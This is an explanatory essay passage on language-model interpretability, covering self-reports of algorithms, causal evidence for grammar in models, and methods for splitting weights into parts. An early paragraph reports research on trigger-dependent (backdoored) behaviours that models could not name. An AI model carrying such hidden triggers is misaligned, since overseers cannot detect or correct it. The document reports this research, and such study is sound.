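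These findings are compatible with the addition case because the reports describe different things. "I take risks" describes the model's function, so anyone can check it by offering the model more gambles. Checking the model's answers to sums can't confirm "I carried the 1", because that report describes the algorithm. A model might even predict its own behaviour without access to the algorithm's steps, by working out what it would answer and describing that.

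Betley and colleagues also tested behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. The models could sometimes tell that their behaviour depended on a trigger, but by default they could not state what it was. So even for a rule about behaviour, a model may be able to report the general tendency but not the condition that sets it off.

To show that a model can report its algorithm, researchers would need two models that get the same answers by different known methods, one by carrying and the other by combining an estimate with a last digit. If both models' explanations described carrying the 1, they would be worthless as evidence of how the models got their answers. There would be some reason to believe the explanations if each matched its model's method and changed when researchers changed that method.

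## Do language models contain a grammar?

Researchers can check a network's sums against the rules of arithmetic, but nobody has a complete list of the rules of English to check a language model against. Linguists have written partial grammars and still disagree about them. So anyone who asks whether a language model contains a grammar has to define a grammar and say what would show that a model has one, without assuming that a particular linguist's version is right.

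### Competence and performance

To a linguist, a grammar is a finite set of rules that determines which strings of words are sentences of a language and how each sentence is built from parts. Many rules depend on these parts. In "the keys to the cabinet are here", the verb agrees with "keys" rather than the nearest noun, "cabinet", because "the keys to the cabinet" is a unit and "keys" is its main noun.

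Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the grammar of a language, from performance, what the speaker actually does with limited memory and attention. *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) discusses a sentence from a test of language models: "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John." Many readers accept it, although it has three subjects and only two verbs. "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired admired met John" has all three verbs but sounds worse. A grammar of English excludes the first sentence and allows the second, so a linguist would attribute the readers' preference to performance.

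A language model outputs probabilities, and a sentence can be improbable but grammatical, like Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". In *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), the philosopher Raphaël Millière considers whether language models could be models of performance, of competence or of how people acquire language. He thinks they may be useful for testing hypotheses about language, provided that researchers train them in plausible conditions and test them carefully, although people often assume that they capture only patterns of usage.

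### Three kinds of evidence

The most common test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "the keys to the cabinet are here" and "the keys to the cabinet is here". The model passes if it gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. Because the two sentences share nearly all their words, an odd topic or a rare word affects both about equally.

A correct answer shows only that the model agrees with the grammar on that example, and other rules may agree too. Suppose a network learns to turn statements into questions from examples such as "The dog will sleep". It could learn to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or to move the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules give "Will the dog sleep?", but for "The dog that has barked will sleep" the first rule gives the ungrammatical "Has the dog that barked will sleep?" *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*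 (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which networks trained on this task learned a rule based on word order instead of structure. In 2025, other researchers got a network to learn the structural rule from the same data by changing what they trained it to predict.

Researchers can get better evidence by looking inside the model. They train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a grammatical property, such as whether the subject is plural, from the model's activations. If the probe does well, the activations contain that information, which scores on paired sentences can't establish. But the model may never use the information, just as network A never used the spare hidden unit added to it. A powerful enough probe may also compute the answer itself from whatever the activations retain of the input.

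An intervention can show that the model uses the information. If researchers change the model's internal encoding of number from singular to plural, and the model then predicts "are" instead of "is", the information helped cause the output. Of the three kinds of evidence, only this one can show that something grammatical guides the model in Quine's sense.

### A grammar that the researchers wrote

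Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided the problem of the unknown grammar by inventing grammars and training models on strings generated from them. These were context-free grammars, in which each rule replaces one symbol with a sequence of others, whatever stands next to it. One of them includes these rules:

11 → 8 8

8 → 3 1 1, or 1 2

9 → 3 3, or 1 1

The grammar starts with a single root symbol and applies six rounds of replacements, until only 1s, 2s and 3s are left. For example, the symbol 11 can become 8 8 and then 3 1 1 1 2. The model gets only the final string, which can be 729 symbols long, without markers showing where an 8 or a 9 begins. The neighbouring symbols may not show this either, because 1 1 could be a whole 9 or the end of an 8. The hardest grammar probably allows more than 10^80 strings, but a random string has almost no chance of being one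 of them.

The models were about the size of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers. After training, they could usually complete a new string from its first 50 symbols without breaking a rule, although the original GPT-2 design did less well on the harder grammars than versions that encode position differently. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained probes to predict which higher symbol each visible symbol had come from. These are the results for the original design on the hardest grammar:

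| Rounds of replacement above the visible symbols | Trained model | Same model with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 71.3% |
| 2 | 97.6% | 49.9% |
| 3 | 94.3% | 44.6% |
| 4 | 88.4% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 85.9% | 68.6% |

The right-hand column gives the probes' accuracy on an untrained network. Each level has three symbols, so guessing would be right about a third of the time if they were equally common. The probes did better than that, presumably because even random activations preserve much of the input. The high figures on the left are therefore evidence that training produced grammatical structure only to the extent that they exceed those on the right.

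Allen-Zhu and Li also found that the models' attention tended to link the end of one phrase to the end of the phrase before it. They conclude that the models do something like dynamic programming, the textbook way to parse such strings. This method identifies short phrases first, stores the results and combines them into longer phrases. They admit that it can be carried out in exponentially many ways and that they can't tell which one a model follows. Their case rests mainly on probes and attention patterns. A stronger test would replace the stored trace of one kind of phrase with that of another and check whether the model continued the string accordingly.

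This work shows that a network can learn deeply nested structure from strings alone, but not that models trained on English have done so. A network trained on an easier language might not need to learn as much structure. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a grammar derived from parsed English sentences was far easier to learn, and that networks with only about 100,000 parameters could learn it.

### Moving a gap from one sentence to another

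In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" is understood as the object of "liked", although it comes earlier. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. English has many constructions with a filler and a gap, and linguistic theories largely agree that they have a lot in common. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether a language model also handles them in a common way. They used seven constructions, including these five:

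| Construction | With a gap | Expected next | Without a gap | Expected next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked | full stop | I know that the man liked | him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | was | The boy and the man liked | him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | full stop | It was clear that the man liked | the boy |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | was | That the man liked | it |
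| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked | full stop | Actually, the man liked | the boy |

Their method, distributed alignment search, looks for one direction in the model's activations that carries the information "there is a filler waiting for a gap". Let s be the activations at some point in the sentence with a gap, b the activations at the same point in its partner, and a a direction of length 1. The intervention replaces b with

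b + (s·a − b·a)a

This gives b the same amount of a as s has and leaves the rest of b unchanged. Suppose each vector has two numbers instead of thousands, with a = (0.6, 0.8), b = (1, 2) and s = (6, 2). Then s·a is 5.2 and b·a is 2.2, so the intervention adds 3a to b, giving (2.8, 4.4). A training procedure keeps the model's own weights fixed and adjusts a until the changed activations make the model predict, for example, a full stop instead of "him".

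Boguraev and colleagues mainly used a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of openly available models. For each construction they drew 200 sentences and their partners for training, and tested on 400 others. They also learned a direction from six constructions and applied it to the seventh. If the model had a separate mechanism for each construction, that direction should have had little effect. In sentences with one clause, its effect at every position was significantly larger than its effect on two controls. One control was subject–verb agreement, and the other had similar final words but no filler or gap. Davies required a common cause for all the cases that share a pattern, and this result is close to that.

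But the mechanism was less general than the rule in a linguistics textbook. The intervention worked less well when one sentence was about a person and the other about a thing than when both were about the same kind, a distinction that the usual accounts of filler-gap constructions don't depend on. A direction learned from one-clause sentences also lost much of its effect partway through longer sentences, such as "I know who the woman said that the man liked", and recovered only towards the last verb. Boguraev and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how systematic a system must be before its behaviour counts as rule-like, and that the grammar in people's heads may be fuzzy too.

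A more serious worry is that the search might find a direction that fits the training sentences but isn't the one the model normally uses. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, tested the method on sentences with entirely different vocabulary and found that it generalised poorly. They mainly used activation patching, which copies one component's activations from one sentence into its partner and needs no training. In a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, the same three attention heads stood out across the seven filler-gap constructions, and the pattern held for new vocabulary. The shared mechanism therefore seems real, even if the method that first found it is unreliable.

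Kumon and Yanaka also multiplied the output of those three heads by up to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP, a large collection of paired sentences. Accuracy on filler-gap pairs rose or, where it was already near the maximum, stayed the same. Accuracy also rose on agreement when other words came between subject and verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". The heads may therefore track structural relations in general, not only fillers and gaps.

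They found no such shared mechanism for "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context. For example, a sentence can begin with "No student has liked any" but not "The student has liked any". Linguists have tried to find one condition that explains all the contexts that allow these words, including questions, conditionals and superlatives. In the model, the components that mattered varied across eight such contexts. A model can therefore have a shared mechanism for one part of grammar and separate mechanisms for another, so whether it contains a grammar may need to be answered for each rule.

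### Grammar shared between languages

A mechanism that handles plurals in both English and French has to be more abstract than one that works in only one language, which might be tied to particular words. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for such shared mechanisms across 23 languages in two models. Llama-3-8B was trained mostly on English, while Aya-23-8B was designed for all 23 languages.

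The researchers trained probes for concepts such as number, gender and tense in each language. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a long list. For each probe, they picked the 32 features with the most influence on its output. For a given concept, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

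Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages lowered the accuracy of the probes for Llama-3-8B to 61%, which is near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop. This intervention measures the effect on the probes, not on the text the model produces. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had no comparable effect on the model's text.

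The researchers therefore also changed features while the model was translating between English, French, German and Turkish. Setting one feature to a high value was often enough to turn a present-tense translation into the past tense, or a singular into a plural, and rarely affected the other concepts. For some concepts, one feature was not enough. The researchers often had to set features well beyond their natural values, and some outputs became nonsense. The features can clearly affect grammar, but an effect at an artificially high value is weaker evidence that they do so in ordinary use.

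In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) took a direction that controlled a construction in one language, such as subject–verb agreement in Italian, and used it to change a model's predictions in another, such as Bulgarian. Across 15 languages, four models and three constructions, the effect was consistently larger than on the controls. It was also larger between languages with similar syntax, which would be surprising if the method had only found words that translate each other. Where they could, the researchers also tested the directions with new grammatical endings to the sentences. The effects were still mostly larger than on the controls, which partly addresses the worry about overfitting.

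These experiments find the information that a rule of grammar depends on, but as Boguraev and colleagues acknowledge, the method doesn't reveal the complete mechanism. Making a verb agree in number with its subject involves identifying the subject, storing its number and choosing the verb. Changing the stored number shows that the verb depends on it. English distinguishes only singular from plural, whereas Arabic also has a dual, for two of something. A direction found in English might therefore work badly in Arabic, but the researchers couldn't tell from the failure alone that the dual was involved.

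### Some grammar, or ours?

The causal studies support the claim that language models have some grammar, at least in the form of abstract information that helps determine their output. The claim that they have *our* grammar is stronger. It could mean that they accept and reject the same sentences as people (a match in function), or that they also do so by the same steps (a match in algorithm).

The hardest tests of the first claim are sentences where people depart from the textbook rule. In 1967 the linguist John Ross proposed that a filler can't belong to only one half of a pair joined by "and". This explains why "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong. But most people accept "I know what she looked down and saw", which breaks the same rule. *Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) compared 25 language models with people's ratings of 33 such phrases. The correlation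 between the ratings and how strongly a model expected a gap ranged from 0.54 to 0.80.

A model that had learned only Ross's rule would reject both sentences, so agreement with people on the exceptions is better evidence of a human-like grammar than agreement on the rule would be. Boguraev and Mahowald also looked inside three of the models and found that a direction learned from ordinary embedded questions worked well in the phrases where the model expected a gap and less well in the others, as if something blocked the usual mechanism to varying degrees. People may do something similar, but we can't tell from their ratings.

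Children and models also learn from very different amounts of language. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) studied a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child encounters by the age of 12. The training text included children's speech, television subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles. They used distributed alignment search on questions ("What did the doctor read?") and on topicalization ("The book, the doctor read"). Their score is 0 when an intervention has no effect, and rises by about 2.3 each time its effect on the relative odds of two possible continuations grows tenfold.

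After the model had trained on 100 million words, a direction learned from questions scored 10.56 on other questions and 6.21 on topicalization. A direction learned from topicalization scored 7.82 on questions, though the two transfer scores became similar with further training. The model had therefore learned something that the two constructions share, as well as something specific to each. But after 10 million words, which corresponds to the experience of a child between two and five, the scores were only about 3. Children show signs of understanding fillers and gaps earlier, at around 18 months. Desai and Nair conclude that human learners need some built-in bias towards the structures of language as well as a general ability to learn from statistics.

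The delay is good evidence that this model doesn't learn as children do. It is weaker evidence about which biases children have, because the model learned only from text, while children also hear voices, see what people are talking about and get replies. The comparison is also between children's behaviour and a measurement inside a network, and the two need not appear at the same stage of learning.

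Comparing the algorithms is harder still. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) explains that the comparison has gone better for vision because neuroscientists already knew a good deal about the order in which the brain processes an image, so they could check the layers of a network against it. They know much less about how the brain processes a sentence, and they have no agreed standard for a successful match.

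### What linguists disagree about

Some linguists think a language model couldn't contain a grammar of the right kind. Johan Bolhuis and colleagues, in *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), call the models useless for linguistics because they are probabilistic and need vast amounts of data to analyse strings of words, while human language is a computational system that works in a fundamentally different way. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system trained on strings need not represent only strings, just as people who learn language from sounds don't represent only sounds. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment supports this reply, since the models were trained only on strings and the probes recovered most of the hidden structure. The experiment doesn't test whether human language works differently.

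Researchers also disagree about whether a language model can be a *theory* of human language. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach. Researchers on his side say the models' success with syntax undermines the claim that only a learner with strong innate principles could acquire it. The linguist Roni Katzir replied that large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition. With Nur Lan and Emmanuel Chemla, he later tested models on some difficult filler-gap constructions, including "Which papers did you file without reading?", where one filler goes with two gaps. According to Boguraev and colleagues, models trained on small corpora struggled to learn these constructions unless the researchers added suitable examples.

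Katzir's conclusion could hold even if language models contain a grammar. Every English speaker has a grammar, but that doesn't make the speaker a theory of English. A theory has to state what the speaker knows in a form that others can use, and explain how a child could come to know it. A file with billions of weights does neither, even if interventions show that it contains the relevant distinctions. Piantadosi's case is stronger as an argument about learning, because even one general-purpose learner that acquired the syntax would show that it can be learned without strong innate principles. Desai and Nair's results suggest that such principles, or something like them, may still be necessary for learning as fast as a child.

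Futrell and Mahowald cite causal experiments as evidence that language models represent the kinds of structure linguists describe, but they don't want models to replace linguistic theory. They borrow the idea of a "real pattern" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People believe that the moon isn't made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so there may be no single item in their heads that corresponds to this belief, but saying they have it still helps predict what they will do. Futrell and Mahowald think a rule of grammar can be real in the same way, even if no single mechanism corresponds to it.

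That would be a middle position between Quine's fitting and guiding. It suits "any" and "ever", where one general condition might describe the model's behaviour well even though different components produce that behaviour in different contexts. But it may be too weak a claim for fillers and gaps, where researchers did find shared components. Millière is sympathetic to the idea of real patterns but, as Futrell and Mahowald report, thinks the two of them may underrate how much interpretability research could reveal about exactly how a model solves a linguistic task. They also accept Tom McCoy's suggestion that models might turn out to implement the formal structures of generative linguistics, the tradition Chomsky founded, and say that this remains to be tested.

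Others accept that the models capture the patterns of language but doubt that this reveals how people produce them. One version of this doubt is that a language model only models its training texts. *Modelling Language* (2024) replies that training aims to generalise beyond those texts, whereas image compression aims to reproduce the original. This makes the model a plausible description of a public language, one shared by a community, but leaves open what happens in any speaker's head.

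The linguist Philip Resnik imagines aliens who learn to produce human language by reading everything ever written. He sees no reason to expect the mechanisms in their brains to match ours. As a warning, he cites sharks, which find prey by sensing electricity, and dolphins, which use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a dolphin scientist who could open up a shark would still learn a lot, for instance about what catching prey requires. This is a good reason to study the shark, but Resnik's warning stands, because the scientist would be wrong to infer that dolphins sense electricity.

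An experiment on a model can therefore suggest a hypothesis about people, which still needs testing on people. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues propose one such test. People tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered, and bilinguals can do this even when switching from one language to the other. If people share mechanisms between languages as the models do, this effect should be strongest between the languages where the interventions transferred best.

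## Can the weights be divided into parts that each carry one rule?

The grammar experiments changed a model's activations, which exist only while it processes one input. For a rule to be a lasting part of the network, some part of the weights would have to carry it, which is one of the four senses of "in the weights" described earlier. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that certain networks have no such parts.

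Ramsey and his co-authors wrote about beliefs, but their argument applies equally to rules. Everyday psychology treats a belief as a separate item that has a meaning and helps to cause what a person does. They call this propositional modularity. We can say, for example, that Henry forgot during a nap that the car keys were in the refrigerator, and forgot nothing else. We can also say that one of a person's beliefs led to a conclusion while another played no part. Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. He believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief is enough to show that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which one Clouseau used.

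Some older models of memory give each fact its own node in a diagram, so deleting one node deletes one fact. In the networks that Ramsey and colleagues had in mind, no single unit or weight has a meaning, and each stored item is spread over many of them. The small past-tense network described earlier is similar, since deleting its one exception would affect the patterns that resemble it. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like this, then beliefs do not exist, just as phlogiston turned out not to exist. They did not argue that human memory does work like this, and they expected some readers to take the argument as a reason to reject the networks instead.

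### Spread out but separable

Ramsey and his co-authors infer that a particular belief plays no causal role from the claim that no separate part of the network stands for it. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that this follows only if a cause has to be a separate part, which they never argue for. She draws a comparison with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists say that the gene causes the disease, although the complicated chemical structure that makes up the gene is probably not a unit that biochemists have any use for.

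She also mentions a very simple network, described by Forster and Saidel, in which one can add or delete a single item even though every item is spread out. A matrix of four weights is enough to show how this is possible. Let W have the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It turns the input (1, 1) into (4, 4), and the input (1, −1) into (2, −2). But W is also the sum of two simpler matrices:

C, with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2)

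D, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

C turns (1, 1) into (4, 4) and (1, −1) into zero. D turns (1, 1) into zero and (1, −1) into (2, −2). Subtracting D from W changes all four weights and removes the network's response to (1, −1), but its response to (1, 1) stays exactly the same. This is the same kind of forgetting as Henry's, and it happens in a system where every weight helps to store everything.

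A network could have separate parts even though each weight does many jobs, because each part may be a sum of small contributions from many weights. Any such parts are hard to find because there are infinitely many ways to write the weights W as a sum.

### Why one neuron may have several jobs

The obvious candidates for parts are the hidden units of a language model's feed-forward layers, usually called neurons. But many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), the interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata recalls the best-known example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

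The leading explanation has been superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has units, by giving each feature its own direction in the activations and letting the directions overlap. For example, two activations can hold three features:

| Feature present | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Boat | −0.5 | −0.87 |

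To check for a cat, a later unit multiplies the two activations by the numbers in the cat's row, adds the results and applies a ReLU. When only a cat is present, the sums for cat, car and boat are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns the negative numbers into 0, so the network gets all three right. When a car and a boat appear together, the activations add up to (−1, 0), and the car and boat checks each give only 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together. Because the first activation helps represent all three features, studying it alone would not reveal a sensible description of what it does.

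This view led many researchers to use sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of features. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) object in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that such methods describe the results of a computation and not the weights that carry it out. The autoencoder also has a different design from the original network and may have more capacity, so it can find structure that the original doesn't have. With more features available, it tends to split a broad feature into several narrow ones. In the extreme case, it could become a look-up table with one feature for every training example.

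### How parameter decomposition works

In May 2026, Braun and his co-authors at the company Goodfire published adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), a method that divides up the weights themselves. A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, and VPD selects a split by looking for pieces that the network can usually do without. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* explains the idea with two facts, that Paris is the capital of France and that the sky is blue. If a prompt needs neither fact, removing the weights that encode them should not make the answer worse.

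The method first writes each weight matrix as a sum:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ + Δ

Each P is a rank-one matrix, like C and D above, with one "read" direction and one "write" direction. It measures how much of the read direction the incoming activations contain and adds that much of the write direction to the output. Δ is whatever remains, so the sum always equals the original matrix, and training keeps Δ small.

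The earlier matrix W can be split in two different ways. One way splits it into A, with rows (3, 0) and (1, 0), and B, with rows (0, 1) and (0, 3).

| Input | Output of A | Output of B | Output of C | Output of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |

A + B and C + D both equal W. If the network only received the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the split into A and B would be better, because each input would need only one piece. If it only received (1, 1) and (1, −1), the split into C and D would be better. The parts of a network therefore depend partly on its inputs, not only on its weights.

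A second network, trained alongside the pieces, estimates how much each piece matters at each point in a text. Its estimate, g, runs from 0 (the piece is removable) to 1 (the piece is needed). The method then tests these estimates. It multiplies each piece by a number m, which can be anything between g and 1:

W′ = m₁P₁ + m₂P₂ + … + mₙPₙ

A piece with g = 1 has to stay as it is, while a piece with g = 0 can be removed, kept or partly removed. If the estimates are right, the model should give nearly the same output whatever the values of m.

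This is a stricter test than removing all the unneeded pieces at once. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an activation and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both could count as unneeded under the weaker test, but removing only one would change the activation. The weaker test also allows cheating. Someone could invent a piece for each text in the training data that produces the right output for that text, then declare all the other pieces unneeded. The invented pieces would pass, although they would have nothing to do with how the network works. They would fail the strict test, because the pieces invented for other texts may be switched on at the same time and spoil the result. The strict test thus helps detect the difference that interested Evans, between a system with a separate entry for each sentence and one that reuses the same states.

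Nobody can try every combination, so the method tries random values of m and also searches for the values that do the most damage. The full objective, which training makes as small as possible, has five terms:

Loss = a·D(random m) + b·D(worst m found) + c·(sum of gᵖ) + d·(frequency penalty) + e·(size of Δ)

D measures how far the altered model's probabilities for the next word are from the original's, and is 0 when they are identical. The values a to e set how much each term counts, and p is a positive number. The third term rewards explanations that need few pieces. The fourth gives one piece needed in 200 cases a slightly larger penalty than two pieces together that are each needed in 100, which discourages the method from combining two unrelated jobs in one piece.

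### Results on a small language model

Braun and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They left out the tables that convert words to numbers and back, and split the other 24 matrices into pieces. The method had 38,912 pieces available and used only about 10,000. On average, 205 of those were needed at each point in a text. When they repeated the process with between half and four times as many pieces available, the number in use hardly changed. This suggests that the pieces reflect something about the network, not just how many the researchers allowed.

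How well the pieces reproduce the model depends on which ones are switched on:

| Weights in use | Loss on new text | Share of training needed to do as well |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded pieces partly removed at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

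The last column compares each version with the original model at an earlier stage of its training. With only the needed pieces, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after roughly a tenth of its training. This is a large loss, so the 200 or so pieces explain the model's behavior in broad terms but miss much of what it learned later.

One of the researchers' examples is the prompt "The princess lost", after which the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for the pieces that mattered for this prediction, and under the weaker test six were enough. Four of them carry information about femaleness forward from "princess", and the other two respond to "lost" and favour a pronoun. With only these six pieces, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, but it fell below 0.0005 with the most harmful combination the researchers found of the supposedly unneeded pieces.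 The strict test gave 150 pieces, and even then the worst combination lowered the probability to 0.443.

The six pieces do promote "her", but they leave out everything that stops the model from predicting something else. An explanation that names only the parts promoting the right answer can therefore look much better than it is. Braun and colleagues suspect that this problem affects a large share of earlier research on small circuits inside networks.

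The researchers' own pieces only partly pass the strict test. D was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320, which means that some combinations of "unneeded" pieces still ruin the output. The researchers don't think perfect robustness is the right goal, because a thorough search can exploit random noise in parts of the network that aren't in use, but they haven't settled how much robustness is enough. They also say that they have no principled measure of how simple a piece is, and that the model is small.

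Even a perfect result would not settle a case like Clouseau's. Suppose a network has two routes to the same answer, and either one alone works as well as both together. The method could mark the first route as needed and the second as removable, or the other way round, and both versions would pass the strict test. In everyday psychology, we expect a definite answer about which belief was responsible. Removing parts can't always give that answer, so researchers would have to trace which route was active on that occasion.

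### Giving every emoticon a surprised face

If a piece is a separate part of the network, editing it should change one behavior and leave the rest alone. Braun and his co-authors tested this with emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". They found six pieces in one feed-forward matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon but rarely to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the write direction of one piece with the direction that makes the model predict the letter "o". This edit, which needed no training, made the model turn emoticons into surprised faces.

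They compared this with LoRA, a common way to retrain a model by adding small matrices to its weights. LoRA trained on 947 examples produced the "o" with fewer side effects than the hand edit, both near emoticons and in text generally. LoRA trained on ten examples had fewer side effects near emoticons but more in other text. The researchers say they chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to them, so the result doesn't show that most behaviours would be as easy to edit.

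The edit also doesn't show that this piece alone carried the old emoticon rule. The other five pieces were still in place, and the edited piece writes "o" so strongly that it can outweigh them.

### Weights that make the model worse

Parameter decomposition looks for parts that do something. A network may also contain weights that serve no purpose, or even do harm, because of how it packs information together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 Anthropic study published in Transformer Circuits Thread, found such weights in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters.

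The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but it passes information along in only 256 numbers. The researchers multiplied its matrices together to get the direct effect of each token, position or feature on each of the others. This gave about 331 million effects, which they call virtual weights. In the table of cats, cars and boats, the virtual weight from "cat" to the check for a car is −0.5 only because three directions had to fit into two numbers.

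The clearest case in the trained model involves the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", but the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which would give ACETYLCHOLINutions. "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. The model still predicts "E" because other paths through it outweigh this one.

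Someone who tried to read the model's rules from its largest weights would conclude that it had learned to put "utions" after "IN". In another case, a feature is active almost only on line breaks in computer code. It depends on the surrounding code, and negative weights from spaces stop it from responding to them. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it tracks how far into the text it is, but a second path cancels most of that effect.

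The researchers measured how much each weight changes the output and, for a sample, whether removing it makes the predictions better or worse. The weights with the greatest effect were overwhelmingly helpful, and removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01. But nearly half of the sampled weights helped on average. The researchers estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take 2.43% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, more than the original model's parameter count. They think the remedy is a better choice of parts, since the same network can look dense in one description and sparse in another, as W did.

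### Are neurons legible already?

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, thinks researchers gave up on neurons too early. In 2019 he helped find the original example of superposition, in which an image model's car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. He and his colleague thought at the time that the car feature was being stored there and that later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no published circuit in which later neurons recover a feature stored this way.

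His main evidence comes from retraining the same kind of image model, InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. He reports that 99–100% of them do after retraining with improvements that researchers had designed to help deep layers learn, with no change in size or training data. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, where larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car. Under the superposition hypothesis, the smaller networks should instead have combined more unrelated things in each neuron.

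Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2–4%. A neuron that seems to mix several jobs has often grown in stages. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization. The percentages come from preliminary audits, and he admits that they depend on what counts as one job. With a loose enough definition of "related", almost any neuron could count as having one job or two related ones.

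Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) address this partly by testing predictions in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explaining a computation takes no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features.

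inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models need at each point in a text if their loss may rise by 2.9%. In every family of models that used all their weights on each input, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. This doesn't contradict the claim that each neuron has one job. It does mean that a complete explanation of one predicted word could involve hundreds of thousands of jobs, which nobody could follow without a further way of grouping them.

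*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that one reason for studying networks this way was to anticipate problems no one has seen yet. A description that predicts a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text may not help much with that, because such problems may arise on unfamiliar text.

### Where the three accounts disagree

Cammarata holds that neurons are the natural parts of a network. Braun and his co-authors think they often aren't, and that a part can span many neurons or several attention heads, the units that move information between words. In their model, one pair of pieces makes several heads attend to the previous word. Both views could be correct for different layers, since Cammarata's figures for language models cover feed-forward neurons, not attention heads, but they conflict within the feed-forward layers.

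The Anthropic study conflicts with Cammarata's essay on whether networks combine unrelated things. The connection from "IN" to "utions" runs from the input token to the output without passing through any neuron. It would still be there if every neuron had only one function, so evidence about neurons can't account for it. But such weights seem to have little influence on the model's final predictions. The Anthropic results mostly support Cammarata, at least for one tiny model, if "clean" means that the strongest effects make sense, but they are evidence against his view if it means that someone can read the weights directly.

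Transformer Circuits Thread also predicts that parameter decomposition will have the same problem. Two pieces that each make sense can still have a large, meaningless connection because their read and write directions overlap.

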